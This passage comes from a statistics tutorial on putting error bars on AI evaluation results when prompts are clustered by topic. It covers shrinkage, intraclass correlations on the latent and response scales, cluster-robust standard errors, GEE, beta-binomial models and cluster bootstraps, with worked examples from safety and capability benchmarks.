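Suppose the evaluator tries one more topic and gets 8 harmful replies in 25, a raw rate of 32%. To reach 32%, the topic needs a shift of b = 1.80. At that value, the chance of exactly 8 harmful replies is 17%, compared with 0.02% at b = 0. But a shift of 1.80 is unusual when σ is 0.99, and the normal curve is less than a fifth as high there as at zero. The integrand multiplies the two considerations together, and its peak lies where

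8 − 25p = b/σ².

The left side is the number of harmful replies beyond what the rate p would predict, and the right side is the resistance from the normal distribution, which increases with the size of the shift. They balance at b = 1.50, where both sides equal 1.54 and the rate is 25.8%. The estimate has dropped by about six percentage points, from 32% to 26%. On the log-odds scale, it has moved 17% of the way from the raw value to β₀. (The Laplace approximation builds its bell curve around this same peak, and for this topic the area it gives is about 1% too small.)

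This movement is called shrinkage, or partial pooling, because the estimate combines the topic's own results with those of all the others. A simple calculation from the earlier figures gives almost the same answer. With ρ = 0.09 and 25 prompts, the topic's own rate has a weight of 25ρ/(1 + 24ρ), or 0.71, and the overall rate of 10% has the remaining 0.29, so the estimate is 25.7%.

Shrinkage is stronger for topics with less data. With 32 harmful replies in 100, a raw rate of 32%, the estimate would be 30%. With two harmful replies in five, a raw rate of 40%, the estimate would be 18%. Low rates move upwards, so a topic with no harmful replies in 25 gets an estimate of 3.3%, which is more believable than zero.

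Shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average across topics, and they keep small topics with lucky or unlucky results from dominating a ranking. But they can understate the risk on a topic that really is dangerous. If the model's true rate on nerve agents is 32%, its lower rates on unrelated topics might pull the estimate down to 26%. An evaluator who publishes estimates by topic should print the raw counts beside them.

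### Testing whether the clusters differ at all

If σ² = 0, every topic has the same rate and the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression. The usual way to test this is to fit both models and double the difference in their log-likelihoods. For the 20 topics, the log-likelihood is −162.54 with σ = 0 and −153.90 with σ = 0.99, so the test statistic is 17.3.

For a large sample, the correct reference distribution for such a statistic is an equal mixture of a spike at 0 and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The usual chi-squared distribution alone assumes that the estimate could fall on either side of the value being tested, but a variance can't be negative, so zero lies on the boundary of its range. When the topics are identical, their observed rates vary less than chance would predict in about half of all datasets. In those datasets the best-fitting variance is zero,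 both versions of the model coincide and the statistic is exactly 0. Using the mixture means halving the usual p-value, as *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends, which lowers the cutoff at the 5% level from 3.84 to 2.71.

In the running example, halving the p-value from 0.000032 to 0.000016 does not change the conclusion. Baey and Kuhn (2020) describe *varTestnlme*, an R package that applies the mixture automatically. They used it to test for differences between herds of animals and got a statistic of 14.0 and a p-value of 0.00009. They also warn that the stepwise procedure in another R package, lmerTest, uses the plain chi-squared distribution.

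Even after the p-value is halved, the test is often too cautious. Chen, Xiao and Staicu (2019), in *An Approximate Restricted Likelihood Ratio Test for Variance Components*, simulated data with no differences between groups and applied the mixture at the 5% level. With normally distributed outcomes, the test gave a false alarm only 1.9% of the time for five groups of 20, and 3.8% for 100 groups of 30. With binary outcomes, it was too cautious in every setting they tried. They advise strongly against the Wald test, which divides the estimated variance by its standard error, because it is even more cautious. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for some of this, which is that in linear mixed models the correct reference distribution depends on the design and generally differs from the simple mixture.

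Simulation can avoid the problem. The evaluator generates a few thousand datasets in which every topic has a true rate of 10%, fits both versions of the model to each, and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed value.

A test this cautious is a poor basis for deciding whether to correct the confidence interval. With only a few topics, it can easily miss differences between them large enough to double the variance, and in large clusters even a tiny correlation matters. If the results are clustered by design, it is safer to keep the random intercept in the model whatever the p-value.

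## From the fitted variance to an intraclass correlation and a corrected interval

The logistic model for the 20 topics has an intercept β₀ of −2.56 and a standard deviation σ of 0.99 between topics, both in log-odds. The design effect depends on the correlation between two 0/1 results from the same topic, so neither number can be used in it directly. Statistical software often prints an "intraclass correlation" after fitting such a model, but this is usually a different quantity, and in the running example it is two and a half times too large.

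### The hidden score behind a yes or no

A logistic model can also be read as saying that a hidden continuous score determines each yes or no. Suppose prompt i on topic j has the score β₀ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ, and the reply is harmful when the score is above zero. As before, bⱼ is the topic's shift, and εᵢⱼ is the variation from one prompt to the next. If ε follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the chance of a score above zero is 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + bⱼ)). This is the same rate as in the random-intercept model, so the two readings fit any set of 0s and 1s equally well.

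The standard logistic distribution has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29 (π is the number 3.14). The scores therefore have a total variance of σ² + π²/3. Two prompts on one topic have only bⱼ in common, so their covariance is σ², and the correlation between their scores is

latent-scale intraclass correlation = σ² / (σ² + π²/3).

With σ = 0.99, the intraclass correlation is 0.98/4.27, or 0.23. A probit model gives ε a normal distribution with variance 1, so 1 replaces π²/3 in the denominator.

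Sometimes the hidden score itself is of interest. In *Estimating intracluster correlation for ordinal data*, Langworthy, Hou and colleagues (2022) studied how consistently an iPhone app measures the quietest tone an ear can detect. That level is continuous, but the app records it in five-decibel steps. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.8, a linear model that used the recorded values directly gave estimates about 0.06 too low, while threshold models were off by about 0.01.

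Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002), in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, consider the latent figure reasonable when the 0s and 1s come from applying a cutoff to a continuous scale, such as a pass mark on an exam. They see less justification for it when the outcome is truly discrete, such as a death or a vote. Safety evaluations include both kinds. A grader might rate harmfulness from 0 to 10 and count 7 and above as harmful, which is the first kind. Whether an agent deleted a file is an outcome of the second kind.

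The distinction doesn't affect the error bar on a percentage, though, because only the agreement between the 0s and 1s counts there. Cutting a scale into 0s and 1s usually discards some of the agreement between the scores. In *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016) studied 112,633 diabetes patients at 430 UK general practices. The correlation within a practice was 0.032 for a measure of blood sugar and 0.026 for whether that measure exceeded 7.5%.

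### Integrating over the topics

Getting from σ to the response scale takes two averages over the distribution of topics. The first, P, is the average of the true rates, which is the chance that a prompt on a random topic draws a harmful reply. The second, Q, is the average of the squared rates, which is the chance that two prompts on one random topic both do. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, write them as integrals, which in the notation used here are

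P = ∫ p(b) f(b) db, Q = ∫ p(b)² f(b) db, ρ = (Q − P²) / (P − P²),

where f is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Since Q − P² is the variance of the true rates, this is the same ρ as in the design effect.

Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009), in *The Intra-Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials*, point out that the usual correlation has no direct relation to the parameters of this model. In practice, calculating the correlation from them requires numerical integration. For the running example, seven points are enough, each weighted by the height of the standard normal curve at that point.

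| Topic's shift | Weight | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| −3σ | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| −2σ | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| −σ | 0.242 | 2.8% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 7.2% |
| +σ | 0.242 | 17.2% |
| +2σ | 0.054 | 35.9% |
| +3σ | 0.004 | 60.1% |

The weighted average of the rates, P, is 0.0997 and the weighted average of their squares is 0.0180, so ρ is 0.090. With more points, P is 0.0998 and ρ is still 0.090. The ANOVA estimate of ρ, calculated from the raw counts without a logistic model, was 0.091.

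The response-scale intraclass correlation depends on the average rate as well as on σ. The next table keeps σ at 0.99 and changes only β₀. The latent-scale intraclass correlation is 0.23 in every row, which would give a design effect of 6.5 with 25 prompts per topic.

| Average rate | Middle topic's rate | Response-scale figure | Correct design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.027 | 1.7 |
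| 10% | 7.2% | 0.090 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 26.6% | 0.155 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.171 | 5.1 |

When σ is small, ρ is roughly σ²P(1 − P), which explains most of the pattern. Adding one to the log-odds raises a 50% rate by 23 percentage points but a 2% rate by only about three. At low rates, most of the variation between results therefore comes from chance in each yes-or-no result rather than from differences between topics.

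Using 0.23 in the design effect for the running example would cut the effective sample size from 158 to 77 and widen the interval from 5.0%–15.0% to 2.8%–17.2%. For a model that complies 2% of the time, the same mistake would nearly quadruple the variance. The mistake is cautious, since it makes the interval too wide, but it might lead an evaluator to pay for hundreds of extra prompts or miss a real difference between two models.

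### An easy mistake to make

Chatfield (2019) warns that the `estat icc` command in the statistics package Stata reports the higher figure when run after a mixed logistic regression. According to *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations*, a study for planning malaria trials, most software does the same. Martin and colleagues say that the latent figure should not go directly into a design effect, and suggest converting it using a table by Eldridge and colleagues.

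Researchers still use the latent figure this way despite the warnings. Elliott and colleagues, for example, put it into a design effect for a difference between two proportions when planning their refugee-camp trial. If about half of the patients take their medicine as prescribed, this overstates the required sample size only modestly, because the intraclass correlations on the latent and probability scales are closest at that rate. For a rare outcome, the same method would lead to a much larger trial than necessary.

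A reader who finds a latent-scale figure r in a publication can convert it back to the variance with σ² = (π²/3) × r/(1 − r). The integrals then give ρ from σ² and the average rate, so the reader can't compute ρ if the paper reports only r.

### Shortcuts to the response scale

Goldstein and colleagues compare three ways to approximate the response-scale intraclass correlation. One is to simulate about 5,000 topic shifts from the fitted normal distribution, convert each to a rate p, and divide the variance of the rates by that variance plus the average of p(1 − p). With enough draws, this gives the same answer as the integrals, and it extends easily to models with several random effects.

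Another replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at the middle topic. If that topic's rate is p₀ and v = p₀(1 − p₀), the result is

ρ ≈ σ²v / (1 + σ²v).

The formula needs only a calculator, but it assumes that topics don't differ much from the typical topic. For the running example it gives an intraclass correlation of 0.061 instead of 0.090, and therefore a design effect of 2.5 instead of 3.2. At an average rate of 50%, its result is too high, at 0.20 instead of 0.17. The first error is more worrying for safety work because it makes the interval too narrow at the low rates that evaluators usually hope to find.

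The crudest method fits an ordinary linear mixed model to the 0s and 1s as though they were measurements. Without predictors, it gives much the same result as the ANOVA estimate, and Martin and colleagues used it for their proportion-scale figures. It works less well with predictors because it gives everyone the same correlation. When Goldstein and colleagues added four measures of political attitude to a model of voting, the linear model gave an intraclass correlation of 0.026 for left-wing respondents with about an 8% chance of voting Conservative, while simulation gave 0.011.

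Their simpler voting model, without predictors, shows how the confusion between scales can go unnoticed. It covered 800 people at the 1983 British election, with σ² = 0.142 and a middle rate of 44%. The tangent and simulation methods both gave an intraclass correlation of 0.034, the linear model gave 0.036, and the latent figure was 0.041. These values are so close that anyone who tried all four on similar data could reasonably conclude that the choice hardly matters.

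### The middle topic and the average rate

Converted to a probability, the intercept gives the median topic's rate of 7.2% rather than the 10% average across topics, because equal shifts up and down in log-odds are unequal in percentage points. When the median topic's rate is above 50%, the average is lower than the median.

An evaluation that reports the share of harmful replies needs the average risk. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, tested what happens when researchers set the random effect to zero and treat the result as an average risk. They fitted models to 1,000 simulated patients at 20 medical centres and made predictions for patients at other centres. With a latent-scale correlation of 0.30, setting the random effect to zero made the predictions too extreme. Their calibration slope, which would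 be 1 if predicted risks spread out as much as real ones, was 0.79. Integrating over the random effect raised the slope to 0.98.

Equal intercepts can hide a difference between two conditions. Roberts and colleagues looked at trials that compare group therapy, where patients in the same group influence each other, with individual treatment. If only the group-therapy arm has a random effect, equal intercepts don't mean equal success rates. With the running example's values, the success rate would average 10.0% in the group-therapy arm and 7.2% in the other arm, yet the estimated treatment effect would be zero.

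Zeger, Liang and Albert published a handy approximation in 1988 that avoids the integral for P. The logistic curve is close to the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and averaging a normal cumulative curve over a normal shift gives a flatter curve of the same family. The log-odds of the average rate are therefore roughly

β₀ / √(1 + c²σ²), with c = 16√3/(15π), so that c² ≈ 0.346.

For the running example, this is −2.56/1.157 = −2.21, which corresponds to 9.9%. In Pavlou and colleagues' simulations, the approximation did almost as well as integration, with a slope of 0.96. It is less reliable for rare failures, because the two curves have different tails. With σ = 0.99 and a true average of 1.0%, it gives 1.2%, which is about a quarter too high, so evaluators with very low rates should compute the integral.

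### An interval for the average rate

An interval for P has to carry the uncertainty in both β₀ and σ, since P depends on both. The steps are:

1. Fit the model and get the standard errors of β₀ and σ and the covariance between them.
2. Draw several thousand pairs of values from a normal distribution with those standard errors and that covariance, using log σ in place of σ so that no draw is negative.
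3. Compute the average rate for each pair, by integration or with the Zeger approximation.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these rates.

An MCMC fit already supplies the pairs, so steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary. Elliott and colleagues similarly pass draws of their parameters through a formula to get a distribution for a trial's statistical power.

For the 20 topics, β₀ has a standard error of 0.31 and σ one of 0.28, and the estimates have a correlation of −0.39. A quick alternative to the simulation is the delta method, which treats P as a straight line near the estimates:

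Var(P) ≈ (∂P/∂β₀)² Var(β₀) + (∂P/∂σ)² Var(σ) + 2(∂P/∂β₀)(∂P/∂σ) Cov(β₀, σ).

The slopes are 0.082 for β₀ and 0.055 for σ, which gives P a standard error of 2.38 percentage points, the same as the design effect gave. Building the interval on the log-odds scale keeps it between 0 and 1. With the same multiplier as before, 2.093, the interval runs from 6.0% to 16.2%, almost identical to the Wilson interval with the adjusted effective sample size (6.0% to 16.1%). The logistic model therefore adds little to the interval for the overall rate when there is one kind of cluster and equal numbers of prompts, but it has advantages in more complicated designs.

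Errors in the estimated intercept and spread partly cancel, because a lower intercept with more spread between topics can produce the same average rate as a higher intercept with less. Leaving out the covariance term ignores this and would raise the standard error to 2.9 points. The standard output of lme4 includes neither the covariance nor a standard error for σ. Its users can use the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and computes P every time. Goldstein and colleagues suggest 999 datasets. The worst shortcut is to convert the interval for β₀ alone, which gives 3.9% to 12.8%, a reasonable interval for the middle topic but too low for the average.

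The same draws give an interval for ρ. An interval for the latent figure is easier to compute because that figure depends only on σ. Langworthy and colleagues convert the two ends of an interval for σ. Stata builds its interval on the logit scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1. In the running example, σ could plausibly lie between 0.45 and 1.53. The latent figure then ranges from 0.06 to 0.42, and the response-scale figure from about 0.02 to 0.19 if the average rate stays at 10%. Such wide ranges are normal. Roberts and colleagues cite a trial of group therapy that reported 30 estimates of the correlation, from 0 to 0.26, and the interval around the largest ran from 0.02 to 0.67.

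### Converting a published fit

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, published one of the few AI benchmarks with a fitted model of this kind. It tests professional knowledge rather than safety, but its questions are grouped in a familiar way. They took recommended practices from guidelines on teaching, diet and stroke care, and had a language model write many multiple-choice questions about each practice. Each question has four versions, one for each kind of thinking from remembering to analysing. Eight models answered 2,400 questions in each domain. The regression has a random intercept for each practice and separate terms for the language model and the kind of thinking.

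The paper gives σ as about 0.78 to 1.58 across the three domains, which means latent-scale intraclass correlations of 0.16 to 0.43. It doesn't say which domain has which value, but the standard errors of the intercepts make it almost certain that 0.78 is for teaching, with 36 practices, and 1.58 is for caregiving, with 52. Those standard errors depend mainly on σ and the number of practices. The table converts the results for DeepSeek-V3 on the analysing questions, which are the regression's baseline.

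| | Teaching | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.78 | 1.58 |
| Accuracy on the middle practice | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Average accuracy implied by the fit | 85.7% | 80.1% |
| Observed accuracy | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Latent-scale figure | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Response-scale figure | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The two intercepts are nearly the same, but the implied averages differ by more than five points because caregiving practices vary more in difficulty than teaching practices. In caregiving, the observed accuracy is much closer to the implied average than to the accuracy for the middle practice. In teaching, the observed accuracy is above both, probably because the regression assumes that changing the kind of thinking shifts every model's log-odds equally. Mixtral-8×7B scored about 20% on all four kinds, so a single shift can't fit every model.

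DeepSeek-V3's caregiving score of 82.5% is based on 600 questions about 52 practices, or between 11 and 12 per practice. If the practices are treated as a sample from a wider range of caregiving advice, the design effect is about 3.8, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.0 points. Using the latent-scale intraclass correlation would give a design effect of 5.5.

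## Cluster-robust standard errors and the bootstrap compared with the random-intercept model

An evaluator who wants only an error bar on the overall percentage doesn't need the logistic model. A short formula computes the standard error from the scatter of the topic totals, which reflects the clustering. Social scientists have long used these "cluster-robust" standard errors. Miller (2024) brought them to language-model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and recommends them whenever questions come in related groups.

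### A standard error from products of residuals

A result's residual is its difference from the overall rate, u = y − p̂. In the running example of 500 prompts on 20 topics, with 50 harmful replies, each harmful reply has a residual of 0.9 and each harmless one a residual of −0.1. The product of two residuals is positive if the results agree and negative if they don't, so it is a crude estimate of their covariance. A single product is of little use, but averaging thousands of them gives a useful estimate.

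The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of results. Adding up the residual products for every pair in the data would fail, because the residuals sum to zero and the answer would always be exactly zero. Miller's formula therefore keeps only the pairs within a cluster and takes the covariance between clusters to be zero:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₖ≠ᵢ uᵢⱼuₖⱼ.

The first term is the naive variance, and the second adds the products for pairs of different results in the same cluster j. Together, the two terms contain every product within a cluster, including each residual times itself. Those products add up to the square of the cluster's total residual, so the formula shortens to

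SE² = (1/n²) Σⱼ (Σᵢ uᵢⱼ)².

Miller derives the cluster-robust standard error from a regression with an intercept and no predictors. The general version is called the sandwich estimator because the residual products sit between two copies of another matrix. With only an intercept, each copy reduces to 1/n.

In the running example, the topic with 10 harmful replies has a total residual of 7.5, since 2.5 were expected, and this squares to 56.25. A topic with no harmful replies has a total of −2.5, which squares to 6.25. The 20 squares add up to 137, of which 45 comes from the squares of individual residuals and 92 from products of different residuals within the same topic. The standard error is √137/500, or 2.34 percentage points, compared with √45/500, or 1.34 points, for the naive formula. A common small-sample correction multiplies the variance by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of clusters.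 This raises the standard error to 2.40 points, the same figure obtained earlier by treating the topic rates as 20 ordinary measurements.

One topic supplies 41% of the 137, and an estimate that depends so heavily on a single topic is unreliable. The formula also becomes unreliable when there are few clusters.

### When the formula and the model agree

A random-intercept model gives every pair of results in a cluster the same covariance, τ². Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses this to connect the model to Miller's formula. The residual products for a cluster of mⱼ results then add up to mⱼ(mⱼ − 1)τ² on average, and Miller's formula reduces to the design effect.

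The running example has 12,000 ordered pairs within topics, and the average product of their residuals is 92/12,000, or 0.0077. Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) gives a response-scale correlation of 0.085, the same as the Fleiss-Cuzick estimate because both calculations count the same pairs. The logistic model's standard error was 2.38 points, between the standard errors from the two versions of the formula.

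Mandujano Reyes suggests using disagreement between the two standard errors as a diagnostic. If some reading passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, a single τ² is only a pooled approximation, while the formula still estimates the right overall variance. But the check works only when cluster size varies. When all clusters are the same size, a linear random-intercept model with a positive τ² gives exactly the same standard error as the corrected formula, however much the correlation differs from one cluster to another, so agreement doesn't support the model.

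A random-intercept model can understate the standard error when responses are more strongly correlated in larger clusters. Suppose ten topics have 5 unrelated prompts each, with no correlation, and ten have 45 paraphrases each, with a correlation of 0.2. The true design effect is 8.9. A model that estimated a correlation of 0.1 for every topic would give 5.0. At an overall rate of 10%, its standard error would be 3.0 percentage points instead of 4.0. An evaluator who saw such a gap between the model's standard error and the cluster-robust one should check how the large topics were written.

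The two methods' standard errors can also differ when results within a topic are negatively correlated. In the earlier benchmark where every topic scored exactly 20%, the residuals in each topic sum to zero, so the cluster-robust standard error is zero. The random-intercept model gives the naive standard error of 1.8 points. Zero is defensible only if every future topic would have the same mix of mild and extreme requests.

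The two methods can also estimate different quantities. The cluster-robust formula gives the standard error of the raw share, which counts each prompt once. The logistic model's average rate gives topics more equal weight. If the largest topics also have the highest rates, the raw share will be higher than the average rate, and comparing the two standard errors will not explain why.

### How much clustering Miller found

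Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each math problem in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from the ratio of the two standard errors and the average cluster size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Implied design effect | Implied correlation |
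|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,034 independent ones. Miller concludes from these results that the reading-comprehension confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow.

The correlation for MGSM is the most trustworthy of the three because its clusters all have ten members. DROP passages have different numbers of questions, so the average of 16 understates the effective cluster size Σmⱼ²/n. If the effective size were 25, for example, the correlation would be 0.35 instead of 0.54. DROP also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, so its correlation is between fractional scores and is not strictly comparable with a correlation between 0s and 1s.

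Simulated yes-or-no data readily produce similar ratios. Mandujano Reyes generated 250 clusters of roughly 8 to 24 questions, in which clusters accounted for 30%, 50% or 60% of the variation in log-odds built into the simulation. The average ratios were about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 respectively, which imply response-scale correlations of only about 0.08, 0.13 and 0.21.

### Generalized estimating equations

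Liang and Zeger introduced generalized estimating equations (GEE) in 1986. An analyst specifies a regression for the average outcome and guesses the correlation within clusters, called the working correlation. This guess determines how much weight each cluster gets. The analyst then calculates the standard errors from products of residuals, so they remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong. The method still needs independent clusters, a reasonably large number of them, and a correct regression for the average.

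With no predictors and a working correlation of zero, GEE gives the raw share and Miller's standard error. If the working correlation is instead a constant ρ, a cluster of m results gets a weight of m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.09, a topic with 45 prompts gets about two and a half times the weight of a topic with 5, instead of nine times.

The GEE intercept describes the average rate directly, so no integral is needed. For the running example it is −2.20, which converts to 10%. With the small-sample correction and the t multiplier, the GEE interval is 6.0% to 16.3% after conversion from the log-odds scale, compared with 6.0% to 16.2% from the logistic model.

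### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model, mentioned earlier, replaces the normal distribution of log-odds with a beta distribution of true rates, which has parameters a and b. The probability of y harmful replies in m prompts is

P(y) = C(m, y) × B(a + y, b + m − y) / B(a, b),

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from m and B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the response-scale correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), so no conversion from log-odds is needed. For the 20 topics, maximum likelihood gives a = 1.20 and b = 10.7. The average rate is again 10.0%, and the correlation is 0.077, a little below the other estimates.

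This model is convenient, but it is limited to the shapes that a beta distribution can take and is harder to extend.

METR, an evaluation group, tried a version of this model in a post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The group estimates "time horizons", the length of task (in human working time) at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In one of the post's alternative fits, repeated attempts at a task share a success rate that varies around the predicted rate p with variance 0.1 × p(1 − p), which fixes the correlation between attempts at the same task at 0.1.

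A correlation of 0.1 looks far too low. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. With an average success rate of 50% and six attempts per task, a correlation of 0.1 would produce six successes on only 4.5% of tasks, and raising that to a third would take a correlation of about 0.7. The post presents the variant as one of several quick trials to see how much the curve would move, so the 0.1 should not be used as an estimate of how closely repeated runs agree.

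### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by repeatedly resampling the data instead of using a formula. In the running example, it draws 20 topics at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 25 results from each topic drawn and calculates the share of harmful replies. After several thousand rounds, the standard deviation of these shares is the standard error, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval. Resampling the 500 results one at a time would break up the topics and reproduce the naive standard error.

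The method assumes that the clusters are independent draws from the population of interest, but it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. In an engineering post about repeated runs of language models, the job site Indeed (2026) treats each input as a cluster and lists further conditions, including that runs be independent given the input. Caching can violate this condition because a cached answer is a copy of an earlier one.

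The bootstrap adds little for a plain percentage. With equal-sized clusters and enough rounds, its standard error converges to the one from the uncorrected formula, as the table for the running example shows.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 1.34 |
| Beta-binomial correlation in the design effect | 2.27 |
| Miller's formula, or GEE | 2.34 |
| Bootstrap of whole topics | 2.34 |
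| Random-intercept logistic model | 2.38 |
| Miller's formula with the J/(J − 1) correction | 2.40 |

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. METR's time horizon is complicated in both ways.

### How METR resamples families, tasks and attempts

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each containing between 1 and 20 similar tasks. An agent attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

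In the procedure METR described in March 2026, each bootstrap round draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve, separately for each AI model. No simple formula gives a standard error for the result. The intervals are also lopsided, which a plus-or-minus figure would hide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

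Because the bootstrap draws families first, its intervals describe how well an estimate would hold up with an entirely new set of tasks, as METR (2026) explains in announcing the suite's current version. Each round leaves out about 37% of the families, and losing a few influential ones can change the estimate a lot. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, and five tasks accounted for most of the drop.

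Resampling at every level counts some of the noise twice, because the variation between families already includes the random variation from individual tasks and attempts. In the running example, resampling prompts within topics as well as the topics themselves would raise the standard error from 2.34 to 2.66 points. METR's intervals are probably somewhat too wide for this reason.

The intervals are also too narrow because the bootstrap treats each task's human completion time as known, although METR often has to estimate it from a few attempts or from expert judgement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Resampling also cannot add tasks that the suite lacks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

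### What Inspect offers

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has most of these tools built in, and its *Scoring Metrics* documentation describes them. An evaluator who has labelled each prompt with its topic can write `stderr(cluster="topic")` to get a clustered standard error. The `ci()` function gives either a t-based interval, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, or a percentile interval from a cluster bootstrap. For yes-or-no scores, the documentation recommends `ci_wilson()`. When given a cluster label, this function converts the clustered standard error into an effective sample size and uses that in the Wilson formula. On the running example, `ci()` would give roughly 5% to 15% and `ci_wilson()` roughly 6% to 16%.

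Most of Inspect's scorers report a plain `stderr()`, which ignores topics unless the evaluator names a cluster variable. Inspect does account for repeated runs by default, averaging them into one score per prompt before it calculates the error.

### The case for full models and the case for formulas

HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, makes the broadest case against relying only on formulas like Miller's. It argues that Miller's methods rest on assumptions that evaluation data rarely meet, including normally distributed scores, equal variances across groups, and about 20 to 30 results per domain or subdomain.

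The derivation of the clustered standard error uses only covariances, which 0s and 1s have like any other numbers, so the claim that it requires normal scores is wrong. Normality matters only when the analyst multiplies the standard error by 1.96 or a t value, which assumes that the average across clusters is roughly normal. That average can be close to normal even when the individual results are not. In the running example, skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a normal distribution, falls from 2.7 for the individual results to 1.4 for the topic rates and about 0.3 for the average of 20 topics. With 100 similar topics, the average would have a skewness of 0.14.

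*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) supports this with a formal proof for cluster-robust intervals, covering accuracy and other measures built from right and wrong classifications. The theorems require independent clusters of limited size, a common underlying rate strictly between 0 and 1, and a stable overall variance, but they allow any kind of dependence within a cluster. In the paper's simulations, coverage was close to 95% under several kinds of dependence. Anglin's simulations, described earlier, gave a similar result for yes-or-no data from only 20 people.

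Equal variances aren't necessary either, because each cluster contributes its own squared total. Luettgau and colleagues have a stronger point about sample size, although the number that matters is the number of clusters. Five topics with 1,000 prompts each easily satisfy their rule of thumb, but five clusters are too few for the formula. Part of the disagreement may arise because they compare hierarchical models mainly with t-tests on averaged scores, and a t-test on a small sample is exact only for normal data. The hierarchical model in their first example also assumes normality, since it draws each domain's log-odds from a normal distribution.

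In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* (2025), Max Kuhn and Simon Couch of the statistical software company Posit make a different criticism of Miller's paper, calling it "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They argue that ordinary regression models with random effects already handle nearly every kind of evaluation. In their example, three language models answer 25 programming questions three times each, and the answers are graded as incorrect, partly correct or correct. Unlike a standard error for one percentage, a model with a random intercept for each question uses all three grades, estimates how hard each question is and, in its Bayesian version, gives a 92.1% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better than GPT 4.1.

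This criticism of scope is fair, and some evaluators have moved in the same direction. The research group Epoch AI switched its index of AI capabilities to a Bayesian model in 2026, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" as a reason. But a full model can fail in ways that a busy evaluator would miss. When Mandujano Reyes first tried to measure clustering in simulated yes-or-no data with a random-intercept model, the software estimated zero variance between clusters even though the data had been simulated with clusters, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression. Mandujano Reyes switched to Miller's formula for that experiment but still recommends mixed models for comparing several language models on clustered questions.

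For a single percentage with several dozen independent clusters, the cluster-robust formula is the better default because it takes one line of code and doesn't require an assumption about how results within a topic are related. The random-intercept model is worth the extra work if the evaluator also wants estimates for individual topics, or needs to separate variation between topics from variation between prompts. Running both takes little time, and when topics differ in size, a large gap between the two standard errors is a reason to recheck the data before publishing either.

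## Few clusters, rare failures and all-or-nothing clusters

The cluster-robust formula suits percentages based on several dozen clusters and a fair number of failures. Many safety evaluations have fewer clusters or hardly any failures. For example, Gray Swan's 25 scenarios share 11 environments, and AISI tested three models on a single practice network. In such cases, most of the methods described so far give intervals that are too narrow, and some give intervals of zero width.

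### Why few clusters make error bars too short

The robust formula squares each topic's total residual, measured from the overall rate in the sample. That rate is an average of the same topics, so it lies closer to them than the true rate does, and the squares are too small. With J topics of equal size, they average (J − 1)/J of their correct size. Multiplying the variance by J/(J − 1) removes this bias.

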